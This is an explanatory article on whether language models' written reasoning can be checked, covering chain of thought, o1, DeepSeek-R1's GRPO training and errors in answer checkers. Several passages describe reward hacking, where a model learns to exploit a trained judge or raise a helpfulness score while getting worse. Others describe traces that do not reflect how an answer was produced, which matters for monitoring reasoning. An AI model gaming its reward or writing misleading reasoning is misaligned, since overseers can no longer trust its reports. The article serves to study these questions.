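# Can the written reasoning of language models be checked, and can rewards for right answers supervise it?

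## Reasoning traces and what it means to check them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long text before it answers. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, resembles a person's rough working, with a setup of the problem, an attempted method, calculations, sometimes backtracking, and a result. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Developers train such models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming, and the training score usually depends only on the answer.

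Engineers use a model's written reasoning for debugging, students learn from it, and safety researchers search it for signs of misbehavior. All of them assume that the steps are reliable in some way, which a right answer does not establish.

### Why written steps help a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it assigns a probability p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) to every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 runs.

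Each run passes through a fixed number of layers, so the model has the same depth of computation for its next token whether the question is easy or hard. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed the failures of language models of the time at long addition and at predicting a program's output partly to this limit. They trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and only then writes 86. Harder problems get more runs this way. The text also serves as memory, because later runs can read what earlier runs wrote. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory and notes that it gives an outside checker more to inspect.

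Using a scratchpad brought large gains on long problems with a known method. Nye and colleagues trained models on adding numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely, while among those with one, larger models did better.

Later theoretical work showed how intermediate text can help a transformer (the standard design for language models). Without such text, the network's depth limits how many operations it can carry out one after another, but writing T tokens raises that limit to T. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of T logic gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain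 of Thought*, likewise found that the gain depends on how much the model writes. These proofs show what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, and experiments are needed to show whether a trained model uses its text in this way.

### From scratchpads to o1

Nye and colleagues mostly trained their models to write steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large enough model needs only a few examples. They put eight problems with worked steps before a new question, and the model answered it in steps too. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The smallest models gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical steps.

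In the same year, Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" led models to write such text without any examples. That year, Zelikman and colleagues also introduced STaR, a method that samples many traces, keeps those that end in the right answer, and trains the model on them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) recounts both developments.

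To test whether the content of the steps mattered or only the extra tokens, Wei and colleagues had another Google model, LaMDA, print a row of dots in place of the steps. It solved 6.4% of GSM8K, against 6.5% with no steps and 14.3% with real ones, so for that model the gain came from the content. However, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that, with suitable training data, meaningless filler tokens can improve a transformer's performance on certain problems whose parts it can compute in parallel. A model can therefore do computation that the trace it is writing does not describe.

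OpenAI's o1 combined written reasoning steps with large-scale reinforcement learning. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison called the new models a specialized extension of the step-by-step prompt of 2022. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the OpenAI post that introduced o1, reported that the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on the trace before answering. OpenAI added that o1 had learned to recognize and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when one failed.

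Outsiders could do little to check those last claims, which concern the trace. The post showed a few sample traces from a preview version, but OpenAI withheld the raw trace from users and gave them a model-written summary. Among its reasons were user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping the option of monitoring models through their traces. It argued that developers must not train the trace to look acceptable if they want to use it for monitoring, and it did not want to show users a trace without such training. The argument for monitoring assumed that the trace "is faithful and legible", which nobody can test from a summary.

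### Rewards and verifiers

Ground truth is a known correct answer, or a test that settles correctness, used to judge an output. Examples are an exam's answer key and a set of tests that a program must pass. The verifier judges the output and can be a rule that checks whether two answers match, a run of tests, a proof checker, or another model. A task belongs to a verifiable domain if a program can decide whether the answer is right, as in competition mathematics or coding with tests. Most medical advice and most essays fall outside verifiable domains because there is no single right response to check them against.

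In reinforcement learning, the model writes one or more attempts at a problem, and a verifier scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This doesn't require worked solutions, so the method scales well wherever an automatic check exists. Over many problems, the model learns to produce whatever scores well, which may not be what the developers intended.

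An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. It is easy to compute, but its main weakness, according to Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that when a 200-token solution ends in a wrong answer, a single score doesn't show which step went wrong. A right answer also gives credit to every step before it, including the bad ones. A process reward scores each step, which locates the failure if the steps can be judged reliably. Developers usually train a separate model, called a process reward model, to judge them. Bista warns that if the judge favors plausible-looking steps, the model being trained may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

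### Correct, sufficient and used steps

Checking a trace can mean asking whether its steps are correct (true and following from one another), whether they are sufficient to lead a reader to the answer, or whether the model used them, so that its answer depends on them. A small problem can show how these three checks differ. Mia buys 3 packs of 8 pencils and gives 5 pencils away. How many does she have left? A sound trace is "3 × 8 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19."

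Now suppose the trace reads 3 × 8 = 25 and 25 − 5 = 19. The product is one too high and the difference is one too low, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. An outcome reward gives this trace full marks, but checking each line shows that both are false.

An uncorrected error can also leave the answer unchanged. If Mia had bought 0 packs, a trace that took the pack size to be 9 would still correctly conclude that 0 × 9 = 0. Puduppully and colleagues found such cases in small models they trained from scratch on artificial word problems, whose exactly known structure lets a program check each step. Every training trace was valid. On problems of 15 operations, the longest in training, only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems of 23 operations, 31.6% did, or 750 traces. In 234 of these, the model used a wrong quantity that happened to have the same value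 as the right one, and in 119 a wrong value was multiplied by zero. In only 20 did a wrong value carry through to the answer and still match the correct one.

Those proportions will not carry over to ordinary mathematics. The artificial problems use only the whole numbers from 0 to 22, which makes zeros and coincidences common, and the models are tiny by current standards. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's traces that ended correctly on GSM8K and found far fewer lucky answers, two according to their main text and one according to their appendix. They explained that a free-form numerical answer is much harder to get right by accident than a multiple-choice question.

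Correctness also covers the links between steps. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) gives the example of a trace with the step "add 42 to 16" when nothing before it explains the 42. The step is unsupported even if the sum is right.

A trace can be correct but insufficient. For example, "3 × 8 = 24, so the answer is 19" contains only true statements but leaves out the subtraction. LaMDA produced a similar trace for a problem in which a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go inside to eat. The trace works out 12 for each group and then correctly gives 12 as the number left, but it never subtracts anything from 36. A reader cannot tell whether the model did the subtraction without writing it down or just repeated the last number. Wei and colleagues classed the answer as correct by chance.

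Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured "coverage", which is close to sufficiency. They asked whether a person with the user's expertise could follow the trace to the same output without adding any non-trivial step. They used a language model to grade correct solutions of hard problems by five reasoning models whose raw traces they could read. Average coverage was between about 95% and 99%. This is encouraging evidence that traces are complete on hard tasks, but they validated the grader mainly on traces they had damaged on purpose. Readers also differ on how large a gap counts as a missing step. The survey notes that two groups of annotators disagreed on whether a trace must state that a part of something is present in that thing.

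The last property, usually called faithfulness, is how accurately a trace describes what produced the answer. It is the hardest to see. Suppose the pencil problem was in the model's training data and the model would answer 19 whatever it wrote first. It could still write the sound trace, with every step correct and none missing, but the trace would have played no part in producing the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple test, which is to change a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes too. If someone changes 24 to 34 and the model goes on to answer 29, it relied on the step. If it still answers 19, it may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the planted error and corrected it.

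A model can use a trace that is wrong. If it writes 3 × 8 = 25 and then answers 20, it has relied on its own mistake. A model can also use a trace that a person can't read. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening sentences of each training trace, about 30% of the trace, into a random jumble of tokens. The model trained on these traces wrote jumbled openings too, and none of its traces passed the checker. It still answered 75% of 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace.

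### Why length matters

Early chain-of-thought examples were a few sentences long, but the traces of reasoning models can run to hundreds of steps. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all t steps are right with probability pᵗ. For 200 steps at 99% accuracy each, that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% each, it is 82%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the length at which the chance of a flawless run falls to one half, ln 0.5 / ln p. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain that looks negligible on a short test multiplies that length by ten.

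The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how models depart from it. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked it to keep a running total as they named words. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Models that answered without a trace did worse than the formula predicts, because they made more mistakes when the text already contained their earlier ones. Reasoning models did not show this effect. DeepSeek's V3 model, answering directly, failed at four additions in one go, whereas R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,100.

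The 13% figure is too low for a model that repairs its errors. If the model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and a run of 200 steps has none 82% of the time. The corrected mistakes remain in the text, so a checker who requires every line to be true will reject a trace that reads "3 × 8 = 25, no, 24", even though its argument is sound. Emmons and colleagues accept such traces, because their coverage score doesn't penalize wrong turns as long as the reasoning that leads to the answer is there.

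## DeepSeek-R1: training a model on final answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. It published their weights and described their training. Anyone could read the models' raw reasoning traces, whereas OpenAI had withheld o1's. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented the work that September in the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has appendices on the data, the costs and failed attempts.

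R1-Zero comes close to a pure test of outcome rewards. Its training score depended on the final answer and a simple formatting rule, not on the reasoning steps. R1 started from the same base model but went through several further training stages, partly to make its written reasoning readable.

### The reward

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to continue text from web pages and e-books. Developers usually then train such a base model on example answers that people have written or approved. Guo and colleagues skipped this step when training R1-Zero because they suspected that human examples would limit the methods the model could discover. They prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but set no requirements for the content.

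The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a set of tests replaced the reference. The format reward was for using the markers. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the hope was that the model would learn the intermediate steps through trial and reward.

According to the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint, the reasoning questions included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, where the steps are the answer, because their correctness is difficult to determine. The science questions are multiple choice with four to eight options, so reasoning that ends in a blind guess still earns the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

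DeepSeek decided against training another model to judge the reasoning because, in its experience, a model learns to exploit such a judge during long training. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but found them hard to define and label.

### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced in 2024, to update the model's weights based on rewards. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network that predicts from a partly written answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. This network is typically about as large as the language model, and accurate predictions are especially hard with long traces because the model may later retract what it has written.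 GRPO avoids the second network by having the model write several answers to the same question and comparing each answer's reward with the group average.

GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly that it needs fewer resources. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

For each question q, the model writes G outputs o₁, …, o_G, which receive rewards r₁, …, r_G. Training adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

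J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − β D(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) ]

where ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q) and Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

- θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(oᵢ | q) is the probability that a model with those weights writes output oᵢ in answer to q.
- π_old is the model as it was when it wrote the group. The ratio ρᵢ starts at 1 and rises if the new weights make the output more likely.
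- Aᵢ is the advantage. It measures how far the output's reward lies above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations.
- The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Combined with the minimum, it removes the incentive to raise a good output's probability beyond the upper limit or lower a bad one's beyond the lower limit.
- D estimates how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, and β sets how much that movement costs.
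- E is the average over questions and groups, and Σᵢ adds up the G outputs.

For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues used groups of 16 traces and 32 questions per training step, or 512 traces per step. The model wrote 8,192 traces at a time, enough for 16 steps, so by the last step the weights had moved away from π_old and the ratio could differ from 1. They set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could drift far from its starting point. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, they set ε to 10. This lets a good output become 11 times as likely before the clip takes effect, and it puts the lower limit at −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach. They report that smaller values cut off the learning signal for many tokens.

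R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on more than five million traces. This took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors and cost roughly $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the base model.

### One update, worked through

In the earlier problem, Mia buys 3 packs of 8 pencils, gives 5 pencils away and has 19 left. Suppose the model writes eight traces and two of them end in 19.

| Number of traces | First step | Second step | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
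|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 3 × 8 = 25 | 25 − 5 = 19 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 24 − 5 = 18 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 11 − 5 = 6 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight traces use the markers correctly, the format reward adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the advantages.

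The objective assigns one advantage to each whole output, so every token in that output gets the same advantage. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows this more clearly by writing GRPO out token by token. In the second trace, the false step "3 × 8 = 25" gets +1.73. The true step "3 × 8 = 24" gets +1.73 once and −0.58 four times, for a total of −0.58. If the traces are equally long, this update makes the false product more likely and the true one less likely.

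Training can still work because such accidents average out. A model that writes 25 will usually go on to answer 20 and lose the reward, while a model that writes 24 will more often answer 19 and receive it. Over millions of traces, steps that tend to produce right answers become more likely. Averaging does not remove errors that leave the answer unchanged, because the outcome reward is the same whether such a step is true or false. Experiments are needed to measure how much these rewards improve the steps of real models.

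The token-by-token version also divides each output's contribution by its length. Each token in a failed 4,000-token trace therefore gets a tenth of the weight it would get in a failed 400-token trace, so training discourages long failures only weakly. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, instead gives every token in the group equal weight. It also drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model and sets the upper and lower clip limits separately.

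If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a question that a model gets right with probability p, a group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. This probability is 93% when p is 15.6%, but 15% when p is 1% and under 2% when p is 0.1%. It is also only 15% when p is 99%, because the answers are then usually all right. Training on outcome rewards therefore depends on questions that the model already gets right sometimes but not always.

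This may partly explain why DeepSeek's first attempts failed. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint reports that early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, an American mathematics exam. The models' answers grew longer but tended to be repetitive. This training brought substantial gains only in models with 32 billion parameters or more.

### What R1-Zero learned

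On the 2024 AIME, R1-Zero's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, the model soon reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels. Its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

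Test problems could have leaked into the base model's training text. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question, about six million of them in mathematics alone, but acknowledged that this misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after the training. The finished R1 solved 75% of it, and o1 solved 80%. V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek had built on the same base, solved 22%, so most of R1's gain is not due to leaked problems.

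The traces grew steadily longer during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model's own adaptation, which is a fair description of most of the run. But the developers also contributed at step 8,200, when they raised the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

The model also used more words that suggest self-correction. Three experts listed ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and their count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000, around the time the limit was raised. Some of the increase may just reflect longer traces, and the word "check" in a trace does not prove that the model checked anything.

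Guo and colleagues give one example of what they call an "aha moment". While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version of R1-Zero squares the equation twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It goes back to the original equation and starts again. The printed example stops soon afterwards, with the model squaring the equation again, so readers cannot see whether the new attempt corrected anything.

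The model also may not have invented this behavior. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint acknowledges that V3-Base's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and much worked reasoning. To test whether that explains the gains, DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the standard version of the same model scored 7.9%. Outcome rewards can therefore raise accuracy even when a model has had no traces from earlier reasoning models to imitate. The experiment doesn't show where R1-Zero's particular habits came from.

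R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspected that the switching came from the base model's training text, which is mostly in those two languages. The reward did not discourage switching, because a right answer scored the same whatever language the trace was in.

### From R1-Zero to R1

To build R1, DeepSeek first made a few thousand readable traces. It sampled traces from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a tidy format, and had people rewrite some in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on these examples before starting reinforcement learning.

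In that reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the intended language. It tested the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, language mixing worsened during training. With it, the language stayed stable, mathematics scores hardly changed and coding scores fell slightly.

DeepSeek then used the resulting model to produce new training data. It sampled several traces per question, kept those with correct answers, and discarded any that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added 200,000 others for tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. After another round of training on these examples, DeepSeek ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. It kept the automatic checks for reasoning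 questions. For general requests it used reward models, which are trained to score replies for helpfulness or safety. It used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at contest programming.

Training for readability lowered accuracy at first. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0% after training on the rewritten traces, then rose to 74.0%, 78.1% and finally 79.8% over the later stages. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%).

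The extra stages also affect how much readers should trust R1's traces. R1-Zero mostly wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, whereas R1 tends to write "I", because DeepSeek thought users would find a first-person style more engaging. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint warns that this style may "elicit unwarranted trust from users" and says it mainly reflects DeepSeek's design. When R1 seems to hesitate and reconsider, the passage is therefore partly a product of the rewritten examples.

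DeepSeek also rewarded some properties of the trace directly. It scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but it scored safety on the trace as well. OpenAI's standard for monitoring rules out rewarding the trace directly, so by that standard R1-Zero's traces are better evidence than R1's, though they are harder to read.

Filtering by final answer also lets through traces whose errors cancel out, and these become training examples. DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models as well. One with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. Training on traces is effective for smaller models, but it passes on any false steps that the answer check missed.

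### Where long traces raise accuracy

Before reasoning models appeared, written steps helped mainly with mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, of models prompted to answer with and without steps. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

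Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain from written steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. They then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Written steps helped mostly with carrying it out, but a model did even better when it wrote the plan and passed it to a conventional solver program.

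These results come from models that had no long training in reasoning, so they are dated in that respect. The best later evidence here is DeepSeek's own comparison of the raw model, V3-Base, with three models built on it. R1-Zero adds outcome rewards, V3 had conventional training as a chat model, and R1 went through all the stages described above. Scores are percentages, and a dash means DeepSeek gave no score.

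| Test | Task | V3-Base | R1-Zero | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 15.6 | 77.9 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | – | 50.0 | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | – | 43.2 | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | – | 75.8 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in many subjects | 64.4 | 68.9 | 75.9 | 84.0 |
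| FRAMES | Questions about long documents | – | 82.3 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts, in English | 20.1 | 30.3 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA | Obscure facts, in Chinese | – | 66.4 | 68.0 | 63.7 |
| IF-Eval | Following explicit instructions | 58.6 | 46.6 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard | Open-ended requests, judged by a model | – | 53.6 | 85.5 | 92.3 |

R1 gained most over V3 in mathematics and contest programming, but it also did clearly better on science, exam questions and long documents. It improved in every subject area on MMLU-Pro, and even in the social sciences and humanities on the original MMLU. The latter surprised DeepSeek, which suggested that a long trace may help the model understand the question. So the sharp boundary that Sprague and colleagues found did not hold for R1. However, these tests still have definite answers, and many are multiple choice, like the science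 questions in R1's training.

DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on repairing real software because the tests take a long time to run, so the model improved only slightly at it.

Long reasoning contributed less to R1's performance on open-ended requests than the table suggests. During the earlier stage of reinforcement learning, which focused on reasoning, R1's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 74.1% to 83.8%, but its score on Arena-Hard fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. The Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6% to 92.3% in the last stage, when DeepSeek introduced the helpfulness score. The reward model behind that score had learned from V3's judgments between pairs of replies, which DeepSeek had obtained using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

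The clearest case of harm is on IF-Eval, where R1-Zero, trained on outcome rewards alone, followed explicit instructions less often than the base model. The reward depended only on the answer and the markers, not on whether the model followed other instructions.

The evidence is thinner elsewhere. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025), a researcher named Sun describes a test of R1 and other models on scientific tasks such as analyzing and visualizing data. R1 was not the most accurate model but offered one of the best balances of ability and cost. Another researcher, Tunstall, told Gibney that others were trying to extend R1's methods beyond mathematics and coding.

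Long traces also take more computation, so a fair test should let the other model use as much. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens of output. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 and barely helped. The samples are independent, so none can build on or correct another. But GPT-4o differs from R1 in much more than trace length.

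*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared R1 with V3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its long reasoning switched on and off. It gave both members of each pair the same token budget and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the reasoning and ordinary models did about equally well. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 exam. Long traces may help more on harder problems. However, people scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so the 2025 exam may have been easier. If so, leaked problems could have narrowed the gap on the older tests by raising the ordinary models' scores.

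### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Shojaee and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which accuracy on mathematics problems fell as traces grew longer. Models write more on harder problems, so this is weak evidence that length itself lowers accuracy unless the comparison holds difficulty fixed. R1, for example, used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

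The Apple team did this with four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. The other two involved swapping checkers and rearranging blocks. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens and answered each puzzle 25 times. A simulator checked every move.

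The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones.

The simulator could also check candidate solutions inside Claude's traces. With one to four disks, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. With five to seven disks, later solutions in the trace were somewhat more accurate than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none were correct. DeepSeek also saw R1 reason excessively on simple questions, so a long trace on an easy problem can be wasteful and occasionally cause errors.

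The results on large puzzles drew more attention. Shojaee and colleagues found that the reasoning models began to write shorter traces as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

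*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, rejects that conclusion. It attributes the failures to limits on output length, puzzles that had no solution, and the use of solution length as a measure of difficulty. It also recommends accepting solutions in other forms. For example, a model could show that it has the method by writing a short program that prints the moves, instead of writing out thousands of moves itself.

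The first objection is right for the largest towers. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, 13 disks need over 80,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. But the models began to fail at eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves and would fit easily. The second objection also applies only to large puzzles. When the boat holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six pairs or more, so a model's failure there should not count against it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

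That failure supports the third objection. The same model solved the five-disk tower almost perfectly, although it takes 31 moves. River Crossing takes fewer moves but requires a search, whereas the tower follows a simple rule. Shojaee and colleagues say that they use puzzle size to compare results within a puzzle, not between puzzles, and suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing examples in training.

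Small errors could account for much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, its chance of a flawless solution is 77% with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12. Such a model would also fail when given the algorithm, because it errs in carrying out the moves. Claude's first mistakes fit this explanation less well. They came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, though an occasional early slip is possible at any size.

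The Apple team thinks that carrying out a long, known procedure without a slip counts as reasoning, while the reply treats it as closer to typing. The models made errors in long solutions and sometimes stopped early, which limits how far anyone could rely on their steps. The evidence does not show that more training could not overcome this limit.

GPT-5 far outperforms R1 on the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, and the frontier models of late 2026 are far stronger than any in the Apple study and can carry out much longer chains of work. The puzzle sizes at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 failed are therefore not limits on current systems. The Apple study also found that models lost accuracy on easy puzzles by continuing after they had found the answer, and only new tests can show whether current models still do.

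## Answer matchers and unit tests: errors in the automatic check

DeepSeek preferred automatic checks to a trained judge because a model can learn to exploit a judge. But an automatic check can also be wrong, either by rejecting a right answer (a false negative) or by accepting a wrong one (a false positive). With an outcome reward, either error affects every step of the trace.

### How a program compares answers

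A rule-based checker first finds the final answer, usually by looking for a box or other marker specified in the prompt. It then removes differences in spacing and notation and compares the result with the reference answer. The simplest checkers compare the two character by character, while others parse both as mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal. In the pencil problem, a character comparison would accept "19" but reject "19.0" and "19 pencils" unless it had rules for those forms.

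In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often rule-based checkers misjudge answers. They had several models answer 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to decide which answers were right. Human annotators agreed closely with GPT-4o on a sample of 1,000 answers. Three popular rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 14% of the right ones. They could miss, for example, that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, or that 3 hours is 180 minutes. On a harder set of problems, the share of right answers they rejected reached 22%, and on general science questions one checker rejected more than half.

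The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex questions whose answers the rules handle badly. An error rate measured before training may therefore underestimate the rate after training.

Small settings in a checker can also cause errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. One of these studies rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The study also found a configuration that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

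### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so learning depends on the difference between these two amounts:

J = 1 − a − b

A checker's J is 1 minus the share of right answers it rejects and the share of wrong answers it accepts. A rule-based checker that rejects 14% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones has J = 0.86. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones when verifying answers to a set of competition problems, which gives J = 0.50. A coin toss has J = 0. If the errors are random, theory predicts that training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly, as long as J is above zero.

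Some experiments are consistent with this. Lv and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J = 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after this training, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

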